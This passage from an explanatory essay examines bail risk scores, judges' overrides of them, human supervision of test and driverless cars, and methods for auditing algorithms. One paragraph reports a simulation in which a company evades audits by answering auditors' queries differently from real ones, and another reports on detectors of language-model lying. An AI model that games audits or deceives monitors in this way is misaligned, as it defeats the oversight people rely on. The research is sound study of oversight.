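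According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, following the formula's recommendations alone would have led to more errors than the judges made. In particular, it would have meant imposing cash bail more often on people who would not have been arrested again.

The harshness may have come from the local framework that turns scores into recommendations. Utah used a different framework, and the pattern there was the reverse. Imai and colleagues report the Utah outcomes when judges didn't see the assessment. The last column gives the share of defendants whom police arrested or cited for a new offence within two years.

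| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Share of cases | New offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cash bail | No cash bail | 13.3% | 9.8% |
| No cash bail | Stricter | 5.0% | 17.4% |
| Cash bail | No cash bail | 52.7% | 14.0% |
| Cash bail | Stricter | 29.0% | 23.1% |

The judges imposed cash bail in about 82% of cases, while the framework recommended something stricter than simple release in only 34%.

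The last column suggests that the judges' decisions and the formula's recommendations each reflected information that the other didn't. Among people who received the same decision from the judge, those with a stricter recommendation were arrested more often. Among people with the same recommendation, those on whom the judge imposed cash bail were arrested more often. These are only correlations, though. Cash bail may itself change whether someone is arrested, by keeping him in jail or by making him lose his job.

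The New York and Wisconsin results don't contradict each other. The New York study used a flexible model built from local data, while the Public Safety Assessment uses the same nine facts and the same points everywhere. It is therefore too broad to say that either algorithms or judges predict better in general.

### The case for a transparent formula

Supporters of formulas can point out that people predict badly. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what happened was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

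The outcome also depends heavily on which judge a defendant gets. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. In Harris County, where simple rules fitted most magistrates' rulings, Manchanda and colleagues found that the rules differed from one magistrate to the next. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

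Some argue that if judges already behave like formulas, a court should choose one formula, publish it and apply it to everyone. Defendants could then check how their scores were calculated, legislators could debate how many points each factor should carry, and the court could correct a mistake for everyone at once. None of this is possible with the private habits of 21 magistrates. Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly argue that a badly designed algorithm is easier to fix than a person who decides badly.

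Publishing the formula may reduce accuracy only slightly. Evidence is mixed on whether complex machine learning predicts reoffending better than simpler methods, and Ludwig and Mullainathan helped develop a tool for New York that used machine learning but gave users a simple weighted sum.

This is a good argument for consistency, but a formula can be consistently wrong, as the Dutch probation software was. Manchanda and colleagues do not want to replace judges, partly because court records often contain errors and a person must be able to say that the data are wrong or that a case is unusual. A formula that handles routine cases, with a hearing for anyone who objects, would keep most of the consistency and some of the information that only judges have.

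### The case against detention by prediction

Opponents can accept all of this and still object to jailing people because of what they might do. A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent. A risk score puts him in a group and gives the share of people in that group who were arrested. If the share is 30%, seven in ten people like him would not be arrested if released, and he can't prove that he is one of them. He also can't contest that figure the way he could contest a claim that he threatened a witness, because the figure describes other people.

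A court might have to jail even more people, eight or nine, to prevent one arrest for serious violence. Few people would accept jailing nine citizens at random to prevent a single crime, so supporters of detention have to explain why an unproven charge and an old record make it acceptable to jail nine defendants.

Better software only partly answers this objection. Courts using a more accurate model would jail fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble, but they would still jail some. The objection applies equally to a judge's own predictions, so it is an objection to the law that permits detention based on predictions. A court that accepted it would jail people before trial only on evidence of something they had done, such as trying to flee or intimidating a witness.

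Defenders of prediction can reply that releasing a defendant also puts innocent people at risk. A man with a long record of attacking his partner, for example, may attack her again if a court releases him. This reply is serious when the danger is specific and severe, but much weaker when the predicted event is a missed hearing, which was the main outcome in the New York simulation.

### Scoring what bail would change

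Someone who accepts the use of prediction may still doubt that courts are predicting the right thing. An ordinary risk score leaves out the effect of bail, so Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that compares what would happen with and without bail. They divide defendants into four types, and the table applies these types to two invented groups of 100 people.

| Type | Group A | Group B |
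|---|---|---|
| Safe: no new arrest either way | 60 | 50 |
| Preventable: new arrest only if released without bail | 30 | 5 |
| Backlash: new arrest only if the judge imposes bail | 0 | 10 |
| Hopeless: new arrest either way | 10 | 35 |
| New arrests without bail | 40 | 40 |
| New arrests with bail | 10 | 45 |

Both groups would have a risk score of 40%, so a judge would have no reason to treat them differently. But cash bail would prevent 30 arrests in Group A and cause five more in Group B, perhaps because people would lose jobs or homes while in jail.

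Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, because a judge either imposes bail or doesn't. For a simple version of the rule, though, averages are enough. Let p₀ be the probability of a new arrest without bail and p₁ the probability with it. If a new arrest has a cost of 1 and bail has a cost of c, the judge should impose bail when

p₀ − p₁ > c

With c at 0.15, bail is worthwhile for Group A, where the difference is 0.30, but not for Group B, where it is −0.05.

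The framework can also include regret, an extra cost for imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. If that cost is r, the condition becomes

p₀ − p₁ > c + r(1 − p₀)

With r at 0.3, the right-hand side for Group A rises to 0.33, so the judge should release these defendants too. More value is now placed on leaving harmless people alone, while the prediction is the same. With only two options, a court could get the same decisions by adjusting the ordinary costs. Regret makes a difference when the judge has several options, such as release, low bail, high bail and detention.

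The proposal addresses a weakness of ordinary scores, but it requires much more complete data. Imai and colleagues haven't built a triage score that a court could use. To estimate p₁ as well as p₀, they have to assume that their data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is plausible in Utah, because judges decided from paper files and the researchers had those files, including the police officers' written accounts. In a court with live hearings, a judge may react to how a defendant speaks or who has come to support him, which the data would not record.

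## Does human supervision catch the errors?

When software makes an important decision, the usual safeguard is a person who can step in. A test car has an operator behind the wheel, a driverless taxi can send a question to a remote worker, and a judge can reject an algorithm's recommendation. People who supervise a car tend to stop watching because they rarely have to step in. Judges reject recommendations, often in large numbers, but there is little evidence that this corrects the algorithm's errors.

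### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and to report an occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps within the first half-hour. Supervising a reliable self-driving car is a similar task, except that the errors are much rarer and the shift is longer.

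Suppose a test car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its operator covers 100 miles per shift. She will see an error about once in 100 shifts. On the other 99, nothing goes wrong if she glances at her phone, so she comes to believe that glancing away is safe. If engineers then make the software ten times more reliable, she will see an error about once in 1,000 shifts, or roughly every four years, and she is less likely to be ready when it happens.

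In 2013 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, let employees try a system that drove on motorways but required them to stay alert. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. The company dropped the system and concentrated on cars that need no driver. Level 2 driver assistance, including Tesla's, still relies on drivers to stay alert.

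### The operator in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had an operator whose job was to take over if the software failed. The NTSB found that the operator spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone. Her last long glance down ended about one second before the impact, so she missed almost the whole period when the software was mislabelling Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

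They also criticised how Uber supervised its operators. The company had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators at work, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and the company had no adequate way to keep operators from losing attention as they watched over a reliable system. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

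Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. The term partly fits Vasquez. Nobody made her look at her phone, but Uber's engineers had built in a one-second braking delay that was safe only if she was watching the road.

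### Sixteen crashes with an operator aboard

More recent test cars have crashed under supervision too. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opens an investigation into Avride, which has about 200 automated vehicles, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. An operator was in the driver's seat each time. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. The crashes damaged property and caused one alleged minor injury. Avride says most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users set off many of the crashes.

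NHTSA does not record whether the operators tried to intervene, so we can't tell from these crashes whether they were inattentive or had too little time to react. Timing alone could explain some of the crashes. If a car starts to move into an occupied lane and reaches the other vehicle 1.5 seconds later, an operator who needs a second to recognise the mistake has half a second left to steer back. She also has to judge whether the software is about to correct itself, as it usually does.

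Regulators can't calculate the operators' success rate from the crashes either. The 16 crashes could have come from 1,600 dangerous software errors if operators caught 99% of them, or from 32 if they caught half. To estimate the rate, regulators would need to know how many times operators took over and simulate what each car would have done otherwise.

### Help from a remote worker

A driverless taxi has nobody to take the wheel, but it can send images and a question to a worker in an office. The worker might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path round a parked lorry. Waymo says its software treats the answer as advice and stays in control of the car, so a remote assistant of this kind can't brake to save a pedestrian.

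Delay is the main reason for this arrangement. Someone looking at an unfamiliar street could easily need five seconds to answer a question, and a car at 40 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time. Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, but distance causes only a small part of the delay. A signal needs at least 0.11 seconds to travel through about 11,000 km of optical fibre and back, during which the car moves 1.2 metres. Real networks are slower, but most of the delay is still the time the assistants take to respond, wherever they are. Remote help is suitable when the car can slow down or stop while it waits.

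The car must also detect that it needs help. In 2023, Cruise's software misjudged where one of its cars had hit a pedestrian, classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. When software makes such a mistake with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request help. Remote workers can help when the software recognises that a situation is confusing, but many of the worst failures happen when it doesn't detect the problem.

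Requests for help can also arrive all at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm, and Waymo said afterwards that a surge in these requests had caused delays. Some of its cars blocked streets while they waited. Suppose 40 workers can each answer two requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive together, the workers need two and a half minutes to answer them all. A company with only enough workers for an ordinary day will have too few when a problem affects the whole fleet.

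### What a rejection has to achieve

A judge has more time than an operator in a car, so inattention is less of a problem. The judge's difficulty is choosing which recommendations to reject. Suppose a score gives 100 recommendations of bail or release, and 20 are wrong. If a judge rejects 30 of the 100 without being able to tell which are wrong, she corrects 6 errors but wrongly rejects 24 correct recommendations, so the total number of errors rises from 20 to 38.

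Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the supervisor rejects, and f the share of right ones that she rejects. When there are only two options, the share of wrong decisions with supervision is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if

h/f > (1 − e)/e

For a judge's rejections to correct more errors than they introduce, she has to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one when 20% are wrong, and more than 99 times as likely when 1% are wrong. As with the flags for serious violence, rare events are hard to pick out even for someone with some skill.

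This formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which is reasonable for some court decisions but wrong for most driving. An operator who takes over needlessly usually just drives for a few minutes, so a car company can tell its operators to intervene whenever they are in doubt. A court can't give judges the same advice, because someone may go to jail if a judge needlessly rejects a recommendation of release.

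### Two randomised trials

The best way to find out whether a score improves judges' decisions is to show it to them in only some cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Utah trial by Imai and colleagues used the same instrument in 9,855 cases. The percentages below come from the case counts and shares in the two trials.

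| | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the recommendation was release without it | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Judge required no cash bail when the recommendation was stricter | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The Wisconsin judges were usually more lenient than the recommendations, and the Utah judges were much harsher. Showing judges the score moved both groups towards the recommendations by about six percentage points. This shift is too large to be chance, but the judges in each state mostly continued to decide as they had before.

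The table also shows why agreement is a poor measure of influence. Wisconsin judges matched the recommendation 70% of the time when they hadn't seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who had the score also followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's own counts give about 76%. Only the difference between the rates with and without the score reflects its effect.

Errors are harder to measure because of the selective labels problem, but randomisation makes it possible to compare them between groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and judges release 750 of them without cash bail. In the group without the score, 150 of those 750 are arrested again and 600 are not. In the group with the score, 130 are arrested again and 620 are not. Because assignment was random, about the same number of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released. Judges released 20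 more of these people in the second group, so 20 fewer had to pay bail needlessly. They also released 20 fewer people who were arrested again, which makes 40 fewer errors in all. The comparison doesn't require the total number of errors in each group, which remains unknown.

In the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between decisions made with and without the score in errors for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also found no clear sign that judges who saw the score rejected its recommendations more accurately, either when the recommendation was cash bail or when it was release. These results come from interim data in one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. A small benefit is still possible, but the score changes only about six decisions in 100, so it can't improve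 accuracy much, however good it is.

In Utah, showing judges the score mainly reduced their use of cash bail, from about 82% of cases to 76%. By a rough calculation from the trial's figures, 16.3% of defendants had a new offence within two years when judges didn't see the score and 17.1% when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less cash bail with no clear rise in crime looks like an improvement, but that judgement depends on how much harm someone thinks bail does. In the analysis by Imai and colleagues, the more harm bail is assumed to do, the better the decisions made with the score look.

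### Kentucky and Virginia

Trials measure what happens soon after judges receive a score, while states that have used scores for years provide some evidence about whether the effect lasts. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), economists who compared reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, say that supporters often hope such tools will reduce the number of people in jail, but that the effects depend crucially on how judges use them.

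Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases, found that judges changed how they set bail at first, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits.

The recommendations still influenced judges. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges saw risk scores without recommendations. They then began to receive lenient recommendations for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. For defendants near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

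Albright suggests that judges were partly protecting themselves. A judge who releases a defendant against the usual practice may be blamed if the defendant commits a crime, but can point to the recommendation if there was one. If this is right, judges can follow a score without trusting it, and the advice has most influence where it protects them from blame for something they were already willing to do.

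Judges in Virginia received risk scores when they sentenced people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with high scores got longer sentences than before and people with low scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. They also report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky. The paper's 2024 version adds that the scores produced no detectable fall in incarceration.

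One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so their scores are high, but Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges systematically treated them leniently. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. An evaluation that counted only later crimes would make these decisions look like mistakes, which is an example of omitted payoff bias.

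Departures that follow racial lines are harder to defend in this way. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences, even though race should play no part in judging blame. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges in Kentucky were more likely to ignore lenient recommendations for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and the tool increased racial disparities in release. Stevenson's study of Kentucky found no effect on racial disparities in detention once it allowed for different trends between regions. The studies disagree about the overall effect on disparities, but Stevenson's doesn't contradict the others on who benefited when judges rejected a recommendation, because it measured something else.

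A court that gives its judges a score without checking how they depart from it could end up with less fair decisions, even if the formula is fairer. Departures can also make decisions fairer, since a judge may notice that a score is too harsh on someone whose record reflects heavy policing.

### Do judges defer too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign among judges of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, though lawyers often worry about it. In all the studies they cite, judges often reject the algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the score's influence shrank over time, whereas growing deference would have increased it. Members of the public were also hard to sway in one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, where participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

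Frequent rejection isn't reassuring in itself, as the formula above shows. In 2021, Hemmer and colleagues reviewed 53 articles that compared a person alone, an algorithm alone and a person with an algorithm's help. The combination did best in only 16. Most of those articles aren't about courts, but they are a reason to doubt the common assumption that a person and an algorithm together will beat either alone.

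### The few judges whose rejections help

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined which judges make better decisions than a risk score. They studied bail decisions from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States that had developed and updated its own risk assessment. Judges rejected 18% of the recommendations overall, including about 12% of those for release and more than half of those for detention.

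Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because being strict or lenient is not in itself a prediction error. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If 14 of those 80 (17.5%) would have done so, the judge's choices raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The average in the city was 2.4 points, a relative increase of 15%.

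The researchers use the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the outcomes jailed defendants would have had if released. Other estimation methods gave similar results.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they rejected its recommendations, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had rejected recommendations at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, but they were only around six of the roughly 60 judges in the study, so details about them are suggestive at best.

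The successful judges rejected recommendations about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts that the algorithm used. The two groups differed in how they used the rest of the file. When surveyed, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less successful judges said they gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. Court records showed that the less successful judges also overreacted to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They became more likely to jail low-risk people after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

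The two groups did not differ in experience, politics or demographic background, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would therefore struggle to pick good supervisors from their CVs, and would need to measure how their decisions turned out.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the result from Wisconsin, where the formula alone did worse than the judges, because comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate removes the effect of a harsh local framework. A judge can be right to reject a harsh framework even if the algorithm behind it ranks defendants better than she does.

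### Training people to distrust themselves

Dutch probation officers work in conditions that favour deference to a risk score more than American judges do. Their training material said that OxRec, which scores the risk of reoffending, should only support their judgement. But Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found a training podcast that told officers their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. If an officer judged a person's risk to be medium but OxRec rated it low, the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was only a point or two below medium and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly.

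The comparison with a coin has some basis, given how most judges performed in the American city. But the podcast was defending a score whose software had contained swapped formulas since 2018, and officers who took the advice would have been less likely to notice the error.

The procedure added to the pressure. Officers had to complete OxRec for every client, and the software showed them the result immediately before they gave their final judgement. People who see a number at that moment can anchor on it, adjusting away from it too little. The software also put the result into the report automatically, and officers who departed from it had to give reasons.

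In 2023 and 2024, officers' judgements matched OxRec 78% of the time and matched the instruments used with men suspected or convicted of sexual offences 82% of the time. These figures prove little, because officers might have reached many of the same conclusions without a score, as the Wisconsin trial shows. The inspectorate's interviews are more revealing, though it spoke to only five officers. They said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and left them with less to think through and justify. Some said that it could decide a doubtful case, while others said they still had to explain their whole assessment and could depart from the score.

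An earlier university study, which the inspectorate cites, found that OxRec and criminal history most influenced officers' overall judgement of risk, though OxRec was not decisive by itself. When officers judged the risk of violence, OxRec was the strongest factor. These findings are closer to the deference that lawyers fear than anything in the American court studies, but nobody has run a trial that could confirm that officers defer to the tool.

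### When a score changes the question

Counting how often people reject an algorithm's advice can miss another kind of influence. In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (2021), the philosopher Dasha Pruss argues that a risk score changes how people reason about punishment and therefore what they treat as relevant. She calls this domain distortion.

Suppose a judge has to sentence a 20-year-old for burglary. The lawyers might normally argue about how much harm he did and how far his age reduces his blame. But if the first page of the report gives a risk score, they may spend the hearing on whether he is really a high risk. The judge might reject the score but still base the sentence mainly on how dangerous the defendant seems. Researchers would count this as a rejection, even though the score had changed what the hearing was about.

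The argument is plausible, but the evidence so far is mixed. Virginia's judges went on treating youth as a reason for leniency despite scores that pointed the other way. Pruss herself later interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing instrument, which some of them called useless. A tool that judges ignore probably doesn't distort much. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the reasons judges give before and after a court adopts a score. We would learn more from that than from another count of rejections.

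### What a supervisor needs

Time is the most basic requirement for supervision. A remote worker has a real chance of helping a car that can stop safely while it waits for an answer, but not one that needs correcting within a second. Courts have more time but don't always use it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the bail hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A defendant had little chance of changing the result by correcting an error in his file.

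A supervisor also needs information that the system lacks, and a judgement formed independently of the system's. Probation software could prompt officers to record their own estimate before it displays the score. Managers could then see any disagreement and check later whether the officer or the software was right. However, extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome. A judge who learns that a defendant lives in another state may make worse decisions as a result.

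A vehicle company can easily give operators feedback by replaying each takeover in simulation and showing them what would have happened otherwise. Feedback to judges can easily go wrong, because a judge hears about the defendant who was released and attacked someone, but not about the many who returned to court and stayed out of trouble. A judge who learns only from the failures will tend to become harsher. Courts could send each judge the full results for everyone released, with separate figures for those released against the algorithm's recommendation.

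Finally, the person supervising an algorithm has to be free to overrule it. A test operator should be able to take over without worrying that a manager will complain about a lost test. Officers who must justify every departure from a score, but can accept it without comment, have a reason to accept it when they are tired or unsure. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive, but it would also take more of the officers' time, which agencies often buy such software to save.

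## What can an audit find?

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. A supervisor sees one decision at a time, but auditors can look for patterns across thousands of decisions or inspect the software itself. Their findings depend heavily on what the system's owner lets them see.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Fault it can find | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
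| Outcome audit | Scores and later results | Predicted risks that are too high for one group | Errors in the records of results |
| Query audit | Permission to submit invented cases | An input that affects the output when it shouldn't | Effects of combinations nobody tried |
| Code and data audit | The program, its specification and the data | Swapped formulas or a wrong weight | A poor formula that the program follows correctly |
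| Scenario test | The vehicle, or its software in a simulator | A dangerous response to a known situation | Situations nobody thought of |

### Comparing scores with results

An outcome audit needs only a list of people, their scores and what happened to them later. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS was one, and so are most validation studies. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tested OxRec on Dutch records before the Dutch probation service adopted it. Of the prisoners given at least a 50% risk of any reoffending within two years, 60% did reoffend, but those who did made up only half of all the prisoners who reoffended.

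Results from one place or setting may not hold in another. Fazel and colleagues note that HCR-20, a widely used violence checklist, had an AUC of about 0.70 in mostly small research studies but 0.60 in Belgian psychiatric practice. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result for OxRec, an AUC of 0.71 in a test on 1,770 people. OxRec's developers took part in both the Dutch and the English studies, so a test by an independent team would be more convincing.

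An outcome audit also needs a lot of data to compare groups. Suppose an auditor is comparing the false positive rates of two groups, and both are near 50%. With 50 people in each group who were not arrested again, chance alone could move the measured gap by 20 percentage points in either direction. With 5,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points. Collecting the results takes time too. If the score predicts reoffending within two years, a fault in new software could affect people for at least that long before a full outcome audit found it.

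### Changing one input at a time

A query audit is faster because nobody has to wait for results. The auditor submits an invented case, changes one fact and submits it again. For example, if the shoplifter's total on the Public Safety Assessment falls when his age changes from 22 to 23, age must be the cause, because nothing else changed. The experiment that gave language models similar texts in two dialects worked the same way.

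*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this kind of access, called black-box access, is the minimum for an informative audit. It suits software well because an auditor can run a program on the same case a thousand times in seconds, changing one fact each time, which nobody could ask a judge to do.

An auditor would learn nothing about COMPAS by changing a defendant's race, because race is not one of its inputs. The auditor would have to change facts that correlate with race and then decide whether their effect on the score was justified. Changing facts one at a time can also miss an error that appears only when certain facts occur together, such as extra points for women with a pending charge. The Dutch inspectorate could test every possible set of answers to OxRec because there were only 2.9 million. COMPAS has 137 questions, and even if each allowed only yes or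 no, there would be more than 10⁴¹ possible sets of answers.

A company could also cheat by answering the auditor's queries differently from real ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, using 1,500 small models that made yes-or-no decisions. When the auditor asked about one case, the simulated company returned the model's answer to a similar case with the opposite result. A detector that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Adding the model's raw scores raised the detector's AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) to about 0.58 on average, and adding all the model's internal layers raised it to about 0.69.

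Internal access mattered much less for measuring how differently a model treats two groups. That difference is a gap between two averages of the model's outputs, so extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing its inner workings. A company that refuses to open its model could therefore still allow a good fairness audit by permitting plenty of queries. Goyal and colleagues used synthetic data with five inputs, so their results are better evidence of which resource matters for each task than of how many queries a real audit needs.

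Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access. Such access can still be called the minimum, since a minimum need not be enough. Even without seeing inside the model, auditors can make cheating harder by having court staff submit test cases among real ones, so that the company can't tell them apart.

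### Recomputing a published formula

When a developer has published a formula, an auditor can calculate the correct answer by hand and compare it with what the software produces. For the risk of any reoffending within two years, Fazel and colleagues' Dutch version of OxRec is

risk = 1 − S^E, where E = exp(k × (B − 0.0392))

B is the sum of the person's weights, and 0.0392 adjusts for the missing question about migration background. S is the share of people who would not reoffend if E were 1, and k controls how strongly the weights affect the result. For prisoners, S is 0.4450 and k is 0.8604. For everyone else, S is 0.5612 and k is 0.7741.

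For a man on probation whose weights add up to zero, E is exp(0.7741 × −0.0392), or 0.970, and 0.5612 to the power of 0.970 is 0.571. His risk is 1 − 0.571, or 42.9%, which counts as medium. With the prisoners' numbers, the same steps give 54.3%, which counts as high. If the software shows 54.3% for him, it is probably using the wrong formula.

The table adds three more invented people. The last column applies the coding faults that Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found in the Dutch software.

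| Person | Published formula | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| On probation, weights add up to zero | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| Same, but with a drug problem | 58.2% | 70.4% |
| Three months in prison, weights add up to zero | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Same, but with a drug problem | 72.2% | 70.4% |

The third person's result is correct by accident. The software wrongly classed short-term prisoners as people outside prison, and the swap then gave them the prisoners' formula after all. A tester who checked only this person's result would have approved the software. The fourth person's result reveals the wrong weight for drug problems, because that is the only fault that still affects him. An auditor should therefore choose test cases that use every branch of the program and every weight.

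An outcome audit that relied on the AUC would probably have missed the swap. Both formulas give a higher risk to people with larger totals, so swapping them hardly changes how people rank within each group. Checking calibration separately for each group could have caught the swap.

Reading the code can reveal things that recomputation can't. The inspectorate used the software's version history to show that the faults dated from 2018. It also found that the software for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences didn't calculate the combined score that the manuals require when an officer uses more than one of the three instruments. Officers had to combine the results themselves.

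A program can follow its specification and still give poor predictions, so auditors also examine the data. The Dutch validation of OxRec used a routine note that someone was "drinking a lot" in place of a diagnosed alcohol disorder. The note applied to 21% of Dutch prisoners, close to the 22% with a diagnosis in the Swedish data. The similar percentages are mildly reassuring, but they don't show that the note identifies the people a doctor would have diagnosed. An auditor could check that by comparing a sample of the notes with medical files.

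### Testing vehicles in scenarios

A trained driving network has no published formula to recompute, and its individual weights mean little to a reader, so auditors mostly test how it behaves in different scenarios. A scenario describes a situation and how it develops, such as a child running out from between parked cars 20 metres ahead. Engineers take scenarios from crash records, near misses in recorded driving and experts' lists of hazards. They then vary details such as speed, distance and light, and with six details and ten values for each, one scenario has a million versions.

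Engineers can't run a million versions on a test track, so they use simulators, often with a search program that looks for the versions in which the car comes closest to crashing. Such a search is good at finding failures but doesn't show how often they would happen. A car that passes 98% of the versions may be very safe if the other 2% describe something that happens once in a million journeys, but not if they describe something as common as wet roads at dusk.

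A simulator can also model physics, sensors or people incorrectly. A car braking from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but nearly 20 metres if rain reduces the coefficient to 0.5. With the wrong coefficient, a simulated car could stop well short of a pedestrian whom the real car would hit. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors, which no real car has. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, a replayed vehicle may drive straight through the simulated car. Simulated drivers who react would solve this problem, but the result would then depend on how realistic they are.

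A track test uses real tyres and sensors, but the pedestrian is a dummy and there is time for only a few versions of each scenario. It is especially useful for checking the simulator. If the car detects the dummy half a second later on the track than in the simulation, engineers know that the simulated sensors perform better than the real ones.

Passing every known test scenario is weak evidence that a car will handle unknown ones. Engineers fix each failure and repeat the test, so the car eventually passes partly because they have prepared it for those scenarios. Auditors can keep some scenarios secret, but each becomes much less useful once the company has seen it.

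Random sampling helps an audit, within limits. If a car passes all n scenarios drawn at random from real driving, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. A car that passes 3,000 scenarios might therefore still fail in one of every 1,000, which is frequent for a large fleet.

Engineers can use a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate to find the chance that a fleet's next difficult encounter will be of a new kind. They sort past difficult encounters into kinds, count the kinds that appear exactly once and divide by the total number of encounters. If 200 kinds appear once among 10,000 encounters, the chance is roughly 2%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters, and it no longer holds if the fleet moves to a city with different weather or roads.

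Auditors' own tools can also do worse on cases unlike their training data. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when a language model was lying. With the most data and access, the detectors' average AUC was 0.99 for the kind of lie in the training data but 0.67 for other kinds.

### A safety case for stopping at a school bus

A safety case is a structured argument meant to explain why a car is safe enough to use, which a long list of passed tests doesn't do. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. An independent assessor then looks for gaps.

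American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while children get on or off. A company might claim that, in the conditions its car is designed to drive in, the car stops for every school bus with flashing red lights and waits until the lights go off.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its lights in time | Tests on recorded images | Most of the recordings are from sunny days |
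| It knows when the law requires a stop | Legal review and map data | The map shows a barrier between the lanes that isn't there |
| It stops and stays stopped | Simulation and track tests | The planner treats the bus as a broken-down vehicle and goes round it |
| The company notices if the car passes a bus | Reports from schools and the fleet | Nobody is hit, so nobody reports it |
| The tested software is the software on the road | Version records | An update after the tests changes the planner |

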